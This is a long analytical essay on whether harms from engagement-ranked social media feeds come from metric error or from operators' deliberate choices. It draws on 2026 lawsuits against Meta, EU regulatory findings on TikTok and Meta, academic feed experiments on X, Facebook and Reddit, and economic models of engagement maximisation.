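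Lawyers for the plaintiffs in Los Angeles tried to prove that the company had that knowledge, especially about children. Jurors saw a document stating that, to "win big with teens", the company had to bring them in as "tweens". According to another memo, which Hindustan Times describes, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to rival apps, although the minimum age was 13. A 2015 review counted four million children under 13 on Instagram, which did not ask for birth dates at sign-up until late 2019. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports Zuckerberg's testimony that the age rule is hard to enforce because many people lie about their age.

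Meta's research on harm mostly recorded what teenagers believed about themselves. According to a 2019 presentation, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. A March 2020 slide was more exact, reporting that 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. This finding covers only moments when the girls already felt bad, and it can't separate Instagram's effect from everything else in their lives. It is stronger evidence of intent than of causation, because Meta's staff could recognise the warning without proof of cause.

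Project MYST, a study that Meta ran with the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents. It found that time limits, supervision and restricted access had little measurable effect on teenagers' compulsive use of social media. This matters because Meta has repeatedly answered critics by pointing to parental controls. Meta never published the study. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he remembered nothing about the project except its name, though court documents suggested that he had approved it.

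The most revealing document may be a proposal from autumn 2018. Duffy's CNN report, *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*, says that employees suggested a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, with outside experts to lend it credibility. These features included autoplaying videos, counts of new likes and the endless scroll. The researchers noted that Facebook addiction was not a recognised medical disorder, and asked instead which features led to habits that people found hard to control despite the damage to their lives. They thought the service should encourage frequent use only where it gave people real value.

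Other staff noted that the audit might improve well-being, answer extreme claims in the press and forestall regulation, but might also reduce engagement. One of the suggested experts was Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who campaigns against manipulative design, and employees worried that he would recommend changes that product teams would refuse to make. Meta never carried out the audit. The documents don't establish that the likely loss of engagement was the reason, but they show that staff had raised it as a consideration beforehand.

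Meta responds that it continued the work in other ways. In May 2019 it published a survey of 20,000 users, which found that about 3 per cent of American users lacked control over their use of Facebook and had trouble with sleep, work or relationships because of it. The rate was highest among teenagers and young adults. The paper recommended making breaks easier and considering fewer notifications, especially for teenagers. Instagram later added reminders to take a break in 2021, time limits that parents could set in 2022 and default restrictions on teenagers' accounts in 2024. Mosseri distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use", which he defined as using something more than one feels good about.

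Testifying in Los Angeles in February 2026, Zuckerberg denied that Meta designs its services to keep people scrolling so that it can show them more ads. He said the company was focused on maximising value to users. If so, engagement was only a proxy for value, and the harm was closer to a metric error. The proposed 2018 audit would have tested that position well, because it was meant to separate frequent use that gave people value from frequent use that didn't. Meta didn't run it, which is some evidence that the company cared more about time spent, since a company focused on value had a strong reason to run it. However, large companies turn down many research proposals, and Meta's later studies and product changes are some evidence that it did care about value.

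That uncertainty affects all the trial documents. Plaintiffs choose which company papers a jury sees, and they have no reason to include meetings where a manager acted on a concern. Internal jokes, such as the message in which one employee called Instagram a drug and the staff "basically pushers", show that some people at Meta were uneasy, but not what its executives decided. The companies say the documents are misleading about their services and safety work. Records of what happened to a particular remedy deserve the most weight, because the company can answer them by explaining its decision. So far, Meta has explained the audit only by listing other things it did.

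### The Los Angeles verdict

The first Los Angeles trial ended on 25 March 2026 with a verdict against Meta and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called K.G.M. in court papers, said that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that addictive use had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance) and suicidal thoughts. According to CBS News, jurors found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their services, that the negligence had harmed her, and that the companies knew of possible adverse effects on minors but failed to warn users adequately. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

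Negligence doesn't require intent. A company can be negligent by failing to notice what a careful one would have noticed, so this part of the verdict is equally compatible with metric error and operator's choice. The punitive damages are more informative about intent, because jurors had to find that the companies acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", and in California malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Conscious disregard is close to a legal definition of operator's choice, but the jury could have based its finding on any of the three terms.

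The companies argued that family history, trouble at home and at school, and learning disabilities contributed more to K.G.M.'s condition than their services did, and that she had used those services to cope. A Meta spokesperson said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. One former therapist, Victoria Burke, testified that activity on the platforms could make or break her mood. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and were not unanimous. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge has refused to overturn the verdict. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported in July that Meta had appealed.

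The case concerned the design of the apps, and how the feed chose particular posts was never the main issue, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Plaintiffs in this litigation mostly blame endless scrolling, automatic playback and notifications, which designers can build without a learning system. The verdict is therefore evidence about the people who chose those features. It is much weaker evidence about whether a ranking model did what they asked, or whether a different objective would have prevented the harm to K.G.M.

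### New Mexico and the settlements

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million in civil penalties. CBS News says the jury found that Meta violated state child exploitation laws, while *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) reports that jurors found Meta had misled users about young people's safety on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In a second phase, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a state fund for teenagers' mental health and to add protections for teenage users.

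New Mexico won a separate case against Meta that arose after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The case also covered Meta's public statements about hate speech and misinformation. The state alleged that Meta tolerated harmful content when that helped its profits. On 25 September jurors found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading, and on 21 October Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion. Meta said it was confident of winning on appeal and called the suit an attempt to tax speech, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*.

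Both New Mexico juries examined the difference between what Meta knew and what it told the public. A company that conceals a harm usually knows about it, so concealment is evidence against an innocent mistake. But concealment doesn't show why the harm began, because a company may also hide an error it made in good faith.

The largest case, brought by a group of states, went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. The states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, hiding the risks and illegally collecting data on children under 13. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had warned Zuckerberg and other executives about harm to teenagers, testified against the company in the first week. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that Mosseri began testifying late on 25 August and defended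 Meta's record. Meta settled the next day, before Zuckerberg took the stand or a jury could decide the case.

The settlement covers 47 states, according to CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion*. Meta counted 52 attorneys general, including those of territories and the District of Columbia. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years. Later reports give a maximum of $18 billion for the August deals, $5 billion of which depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Over ten years, $17 billion averages $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta denied the allegations, and The Free Press Journal's *Meta Agrees To $17 Billion Settlement Over Teen Safety Lawsuit* states that it admitted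 no wrongdoing. The agreement still needed court approval when the parties announced it.

Its terms go well beyond money. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must silence notifications at night and during school hours by default, hide like counts on minors' posts and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must also give an independent auditor wide access to its information and offer young users an unpersonalised feed. The unpersonalised feed bears most directly on ranking. It lets young users avoid the ranking system, but doesn't change what that system maximises for everyone who stays with it.

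If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar steps, the daily limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more. NPR interprets this as a way to reduce Meta's competitive disadvantage if the others refuse. Meta evidently thought that restricting teenagers' time would hurt it more if its rivals did nothing. That makes it hard to argue that teenagers' heavy use was an accident Meta would gladly have corrected, although a company can value teenagers' time without wanting them harmed.

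A second trial in Los Angeles might have made more evidence public. Jury selection began on 28 October in a case brought by two teenagers, S.J. from Illinois and K.D.B. from Mississippi, who blamed automatic playback and endless scrolling for compulsive habits that began in childhood. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), leaving Snap as the only defendant. Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements were due, so no jury ruled on the claims.

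Earlier test cases had also ended without a verdict. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen after K.G.M. either settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen for trial settled with every company. K.G.M.'s case is therefore the only Los Angeles test case to have reached a verdict. The settlements and dropped claims are poor evidence about guilt. People close to Meta told the news agency AFP that it settled with K.D.B. for business reasons, and The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out that settling limits costs and keeps executives' testimony and internal papers out of public view.

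### The European Commission and the ranking system itself

European Union regulators have come closer to addressing ranking. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, without having to show that the company intended harm.

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law. It concluded that rewarding people with new videos through endless scrolling could put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). TikTok called the finding categorically false. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram, citing their highly personalised recommender systems as well as endless scrolling,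 automatic playback and notifications (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* reports the Commission's July finding that Meta disregarded available information about how long minors used its services at night and about how optimising short videos and Stories could lead to excessive use. The Commission also found that teenagers could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools. It suggested that Meta turn off endless scrolling and automatic playback by default and make its recommendations less focused on engagement. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the decision's legal basis contestable and treats the decision as largely strategic and symbolic.

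On 6 November the Commission issued findings on TikTok's recommendation algorithm. The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed* quotes its view that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more the feed recommends similar content, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on preferences that users state outright. A senior EU official acknowledged that the target was the company's engagement-based business model. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, and said it gave users direct control over what they see.

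The Commission also found that the feed kept suggesting similar videos after people had told TikTok they didn't like them, and that the "not interested" button might not be enough to change what they saw. TikTok's engineers decide how much the button counts against a prediction that the person will keep watching. If they gave it little weight, the system ignored users because it was following its operator. Showing that the system disobeyed TikTok would require evidence that the company had told it to respect the button and that it had found a way around the instruction. Nothing in the published findings suggests that this happened. The findings on TikTok and Meta are all preliminary, and the companies may examine the Commission's files and reply before it makes a final decision.

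## Experiments on live feeds

To measure how ranking affects users, researchers change it for some of them and compare the results. Companies run these tests constantly but publish few of them. Academics have run their own on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, either in partnership with the company or with browser extensions that record or rearrange a feed on the user's own computer.

These experiments help separate metric error from the operator's choice because they can show whether ranking for quick engagement drives people away over months or keeps them coming back to posts they say they don't want.

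### What people say they want to see

In a 2021 paper, Smitha Milli and colleagues inferred what Twitter users valued from their behavior. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit in which she and a different group of colleagues asked users directly. The audit covered 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system had chosen for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological list was the baseline because it reflected the person's own decisions about whom to follow. Participants then went through the roughly twenty tweets in random order and recorded their own emotions about each one, the emotions they saw in its author, and whether they wanted to see tweets like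 it. For political tweets, they also recorded how they now felt about their own side and the other side.

Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 SD would move someone from the middle of a line of 100 people to about 59th place, and 0.03 SD would move them to 51st.

Compared with the chronological tweets, the ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility between political camps (0.24 SD). After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and a little better about their own side (0.08 SD). Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranked feed succeeded in getting people to spend more time on it, but people wanted the ranked tweets only 0.06 SD more than the chronological ones overall, and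 wanted the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD less.

The ranked tweets left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted that happiness would rise and the other three emotions would fall. They reasoned that companies keep whatever brings people back, and that pleasant feelings would do so.

Milli and colleagues then sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, but most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking a feed by users' own answers would therefore please them more but could still harm public debate. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they removed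 much of the hostility without showing people more from their own side, which suggests that pleasing users and protecting public debate need not conflict.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit captured a single moment. The ranking system had also influenced the baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the system has shown them. The differences between the two lists may therefore understate the system's effect on people's feeds over the years.

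### Whether the feed matches people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked whether X's ranking matched what people care about in general, a broader question than whether they like particular tweets. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The participants stated their priorities among 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and achievement. An extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from their For You feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed. This let the researchers estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

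They compared the results with each person's priorities by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The values in posts from followed accounts correlated moderately with people's own (0.30), while the values that the ranking system promoted had a slight negative correlation (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlations were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The system promoted posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others and being dependable.

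Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies cause the mismatch. People generally liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats slightly conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but the weights that Twitter published in 2023 counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post about border security would then see more such posts and argue again.

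The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers had value labels for only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of those were replies, the finding is based on about 65 replies. The published weights were also more than a year old when the study began, and X may have changed them. The study also does not rule out that X promoted conservative posts for reasons unrelated to replies. Epstein and colleagues write that the mechanism still needs a causal test. Some publicity for the study overstated its findings. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but most of the engagement in the study was with posts that fitted people's values.

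The strongest support for the explanation came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. After the study appeared, he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry, and that the company had known angry replies were spreading such posts. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that in July X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts from friends, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Outsiders cannot check that figure. But his statement shows that X understood the effect and considered it a fault, and that it still wanted replies, which it tried to get from conversations between friends, much as Facebook had in 2018. Bier did not say how long X had known before it acted, but during that period, at least, the harm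 was no longer unforeseen.

The 2026 study is separate from a 2025 preprint, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, which shares several of its researchers and also uses Schwartz's values. Rather than trying to explain X's feed, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) built an alternative and tested it on 141 people in one experiment and 250 in another. In an article for general readers, republished by Stuff, the 2026 team calls this value-sorting work "other research".

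In the 2025 experiments, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues re-sorted each participant's own X feed by values the participant had chosen, through either a questionnaire or a set of controls, and showed it unlabelled beside X's version. People could generally tell which feed reflected their values, though less easily when they had adjusted many values at once. The new order had almost nothing in common with X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 across 188 re-sorted feeds. The results show that a feed can be re-sorted to reflect the values users choose, but not that users would enjoy it more or be better off with it, since the experiments tested whether people could recognise the feed rather than how they would find it over a longer period.

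### Attitudes and polarisation

If ranking shows people angrier posts than they want, it might also change what they think. The largest experiments on this question ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta gave some users a mostly chronological feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, probably because Meta's usual ranking places such sources lower. Political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertising also found no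 effect on polarisation.

Companies have had similar results on well-being. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group that had kept the old one for six months. General well-being was the same in both groups, although Zuckerberg had presented the change as good for it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Most experiments are too small to detect such a change. An average can also hide a larger effect on some users. A 1 per cent change overall may be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of users. Diet videos, for example, may have a large effect on someone with an eating disorder even if they have none on most viewers.

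Switching off a ranking system may also be a poor test of what it did when it was on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching the ranked feed both on and off with nearly 5,000 X users, 76 per cent of whom already used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They worked without X's cooperation, so X could not influence the design, but they had to rely on most participants' self-reports of whether they had complied. About 85 per cent said they had complied always or most of the time.

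Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more engaged (0.14 SD) and their views on policy and current events became more conservative (0.12 SD). For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among people who began on the ranked feed, those who switched it off showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected how strongly people identified with a party, how hostile they felt towards the other party, or how satisfied they were with their lives.

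Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people followed. Those who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts they would still see if they returned to the chronological feed. People who already used the ranked feed had perhaps made such choices long before the experiment, so switching it off changed little. This could also explain the 2020 results on Facebook and Instagram, where most users had spent years with ranking. The asymmetry could also arise because people who choose a chronological feed differ from others in ways the researchers could not observe. The group that began on the chronological feed was also fairly small, at 1,206 people.

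The experiment comes close to the two-group test that zdgroff proposed for Russell's claim. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds of people who had used the ranked feed for seven weeks with those of people who had not. The exposed group's chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts, so ranking had changed what people chose to see. For Russell's claim to hold, these people must also have become easier to predict, and the system must have gained clicks as a result. The experiment measured neither, and a system that simply showed popular conservative posts would have had the same effect.

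Other researchers have changed the ranking instead of removing it. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. Moving these posts down warmed people's feelings towards the opposing party by about 2.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100 within ten days.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to three services and to six months that included the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, three of which they had chosen in an open competition. One alternative moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and another also moved down insults and outrage. Two replaced political posts, one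 with posts that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans and the other with posts that a language model judged valuable to both. The last added news from 95 politically varied sources.

Across the five alternatives, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on the same scale, and a broader index of polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. Stray and colleagues compare the change in the gap with about two and a half years of the recent rise in American polarisation. Feeds that ranked outrage lower and feeds that added news had the clearest effects, at just over 0.04 SD each. The researchers found no change in well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for partisan violence.

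The effect is small, at 0.027 SD, and only just statistically significant. Stray and colleagues had planned to examine ten outcomes, so one might be significant by chance. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for analysis, and the last survey drew 3,739 responses, although dropout rates did not differ between the groups. The result is more credible because it resembles Piccardi's and because all five alternatives had effects in the same direction. It is also compatible with the earlier null results, and it is below the 0.05 SD that Cunningham and colleagues give as the usual ceiling.

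Some experiments outside live feeds point to a stronger role for ranking. In the second of two controlled experiments in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), a ranking that both rewarded engagement and personalised its results made audiences more polarised and led them to choose more extreme material. Controlled experiments can separate the effects of engagement rewards and personalisation, which is hard on a commercial service. However, Stray and colleagues caution that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to real use.

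### Whether quick engagement pays the operator

Companies publish little about the long-run effects of ranking. The best collection of evidence is the review by Cunningham and colleagues, which grew out of a one-day workshop with 18 people from seven major platforms, three universities and an institute. The participants shared what they had seen at work, mostly without naming their companies. The review presents their claims alongside public evidence, much of it from leaked Facebook documents.

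Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of goal that a company can mean when it says it maximises engagement. The top level is company-wide goals, such as revenue and daily users. Teams have goals that they measure over 6 to 12 months by comparing most users with a holdout, a random group that does not get the new features. Engineers decide whether to launch a particular change after a test that typically lasts one or two weeks. The bottom level is the weights in the ranking formula. Each level is a proxy for the one above it, so a change can pass its launch test and still damage the company's goals without anyone disobeying or making a mistake in their own job.

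The early and later results differed in four public cases. Three are in the review, and the fourth is the notification test that Narayanan mentions.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group | Activity rose, with about 0.4% more posts viewed after one month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group after three months |
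| YouTube counted watch time as well as clicks | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| Facebook sent more notifications | Engagement rose | Engagement fell over a year |

Quality signals are scores for a post that don't depend on who is reading it, such as a prediction that it is clickbait. In Facebook's test, the signals against clickbait and against pages stuffed with advertisements mattered most. A two-week launch test would probably have favoured removing them, and Facebook would have learned only much later that it had lost activity. By Facebook's own standard, this would have been a metric error. The company avoided it for most users by keeping the signals and running the test long enough to see the result reverse.

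However, quality signals only refine engagement ranking, and operators have a strong case for engagement ranking itself. Several companies told the workshop that they had kept random groups of users on chronological feeds for months or years. These users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to keep coming back, and the gap did not close. In one Facebook test, time spent had fallen by 3 per cent after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Users in a group that Twitter had kept on chronological order since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. These tests don't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the normal feed also contains quality signals and the chronological feeds usually kept some filters. Still, they are evidence against the view that engagement ranking is one large metric error that companies will abandon once they look far enough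 ahead, because it still benefits operators over several years.

Operators could still gain from making small corrections to engagement ranking. Besides quality signals, they can use surveys that ask about a particular post, such as whether it was worth the reader's time. Few people answer, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. One reported that its predictions typically correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with people's actual answers, which helps explain why companies rely on clicks. Several reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

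Surveys are an imperfect measure of what users want because the wording affects the answers. Workshop participants reported large differences between asking people whether a post made them angry and asking whether it would make others angry. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its existing measures of misinformation. Choosing the question this way would have let the company cite users' answers to justify demoting posts it already wanted to demote.

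*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually tend to choose with recommendations based on what they would ideally choose. People were more likely to take up the suggestions based on their actual choices and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If people acted on these answers, a company that optimised for their immediate choices would lose customers. But they were describing what they would do in future, and in long-running tests people return to engagement-ranked feeds more than to chronological ones. A later section covers theories of why people stay on feeds they don't value.

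In the new feed experiments, Stray and colleagues also recorded how long people spent on each service, which bears on the operator's interests. With the alternative rankings, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes a day on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X. Reducing polarisation on Facebook therefore meant losing active time, as operator's choice would predict. X's ranking was apparently not maximising time, the measure by which Musk has since judged it, so a less divisive feed might have served both X and the public. That is a metric error by X's own standard, though a modest one of about two hours a year for each user.

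Two details weaken this conclusion. The extension worked only on desktop computers, whereas most people read social media on their phones, so it is unclear whether total use of X rose. Participants with the alternative feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on social media than the control group, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. Someone might spend longer on X because it has become more interesting or because it now takes longer to find the posts they came for, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of minutes alone.

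If better ranking sometimes benefits companies, one possible reason they haven't already found it is statistical. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a company can't easily work out which weights maximise retention. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so companies can try only a few of the possible combinations. Past records are plentiful but misleading, because people who comment a lot differ in other ways from people who don't. A company could therefore fail to find the retention-maximising formula even if it was trying to.

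Another reason is that companies rarely hear from the users who would prefer something else. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document from 2021, taken from a court case, in which 0.72 per cent of users hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35 per cent left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. The first figure fits Vendrov's guess that hardly anyone would use a switch for inflammatory political news. Low use of a control is therefore a poor measure of how many people would be content with the setting it offers, and the company decides the default.

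The public evidence probably makes metric error look more common than it is. Companies have good reason to publicise tests in which a better feed also kept people watching, as YouTube did, and little reason to publicise tests in which it drove them away. Adopting a profitable remedy also reveals little about a company's motives, because a company that cared only about profit would adopt it too. Nor does the use of quality signals prove that these signals help retention, since Cunningham and colleagues note that companies also use them to satisfy advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press. Cases where a remedy appeared to reduce engagement, such as the limits on reshares that Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend in 2020, are better evidence of motive. But nobody outside Meta knows whether a two-year test would have turned that loss into a gain as well.

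### Effects beyond the reach of a feed experiment

A six-month experiment is long for research on attitudes, but it could miss effects that build up over years. If ranking widened the gap in feelings between the parties by 0.1 points a year (an invented figure), the effect over six months would be 0.05 points, one-thirtieth of the change that Stray and colleagues could barely detect with more than 9,000 people. Over twenty years it would be 2 points, larger than anything they measured. Earlier exposure to ranking is also a problem. If Gauthier and colleagues are right that people keep following the accounts they found through the ranked feed, then most adults who might join an experiment today have already received the treatment, and no group remains to show what they would have been like without it.

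Like a company's own A/B tests, these experiments do not measure the effects of anything that reaches both groups, such as the angrier posts that politicians write because the ranking rewards them. Such posts can also reach people without accounts, when a newspaper reports them or the politician repeats them on television. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the ranking for everyone would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, because less polarised users would share calmer posts and creators would adapt to the new incentives. This is plausible, but their design could not test it, and a change for everyone might also cause harms that a small trial would not detect. To measure either, researchers would have to change the feed for whole cities or countries and compare them with others, which outsiders cannot do with a browser extension.

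These experiments also can't show what a company intended. Milli and colleagues' participants would have given the same answers about political tweets whether Twitter's staff had overlooked the problem, were still looking for a remedy, or had decided that the extra time users spent was worth it. Bier's remark that X was aware of the effect of angry replies gave outsiders information that no survey of users could provide. Long-running company tests come closest to showing intent, because they produce dated results that particular people received. Facebook's staff had the one-month figures for the group without quality signals long before the two-year figures, and a decision to drop the signals would have implied different intentions depending on which figures they had seen.

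## Economic models in which a company profits from a worse feed

A feed can leave its users worse off even when the ranking system works perfectly and nobody at the company has made a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman opens an app to catch up on local news. A short feed takes 20 minutes and is worth 10 to her. A long feed, which mixes the news with filler, takes 45 minutes and is worth 6. If she values her time at 0.1 a minute, she gains 10 − 2 = 8 from the short feed and 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 from the long one. The operator earns the same advertising revenue for every minute she stays, so it earns more than twice as much from the long feed. If the app offers only the long feed, she still uses it because 1.5 is better than nothing.

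A system that served her the long feed would be obeying its operator, and the operator would see no sign of trouble in her behaviour, since she comes back every day and stays for 45 minutes. The operator could stretch the same material to almost 60 minutes before losing her, because an hour of her time is worth 6. Economists and computer scientists have formally modelled how far an operator can take this and what might stop it.

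### A user who makes no mistakes

Hébert and Zhong (2022), in *Engagement Maximization*, ask how much of a user's gain such an operator can take. Their user wants information for a decision, such as which car to buy. She can absorb only so much per minute and can stop whenever she likes. Apart from what she learns, each minute leaves her worse off, even counting any enjoyment. She understands how the platform chooses what to show her and draws the right conclusion from every item. The platform knows her preferences perfectly and controls everything she sees. It earns money from her attention and has no stake in which car she buys.

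Hébert and Zhong prove that, under the platform's best strategy, a user choosing a car spends a long time on the service and ends up no better off than if she had chosen with no information. In their numerical example, she has two options that are equally likely to be right. She gains 1 if she chooses correctly, loses 1 if she doesn't, and loses 2 for each unit of time she waits. Without information, her expected gain is zero. On the platform, she waits for an item that points to one of the options, then acts on it. Because her capacity to process information is limited, more reliable items have to come less often.

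If a user could design the stream herself, she would choose a useful item that is right 73 per cent of the time and arrives after 0.11 units of time on average. She would expect to gain 0.46 from the decision and lose 0.22 by waiting, for a net gain of 0.24. The platform does better with a rarer and more reliable item. If the item is right 92 per cent of the time and takes 0.40 units to arrive, she gains 0.83 and loses 0.81, so she stays 3.6 times as long for a net gain of 0.02. She doesn't give up halfway, because until the useful item arrives she is in the same position as when she started, and waiting is still just worthwhile. The platform can make the item slightly rarer still, until her net gain reaches zero.

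The user in this example loses time becoming better informed than she wanted to be. Hébert and Zhong call her final beliefs extreme and loosely compare the process to going down a rabbit hole. But by "extreme" they mean confident, and the information is accurate, so the result lends little support to Russell's claim that feeds push people towards extreme politics.

The result depends on the platform's control over what the user sees. It doesn't depend on weak willpower or false information. The platform doesn't have to commit to a strategy in advance, since it never promises the user more than the minimum that keeps her there. In a version that Hébert and Zhong consider, no single item can change her mind by much. If there are also only two possible states of the world, the platform can do no better than offer the stream she would have chosen herself. If there is instead no limit on how fast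 she can absorb information, she would like the answer immediately, but the platform delays it until the wait cancels out the answer's value to her. When the cost of her time rises as she stays, Hébert and Zhong can prove their results only in symmetrical cases.

Real platforms know much less about their users than Hébert and Zhong assume, and most recommended posts draw no response. They present their assumptions as the state platforms would reach with unlimited data and computing power, so a net gain of zero is best read as a limit, not an estimate for any existing feed.

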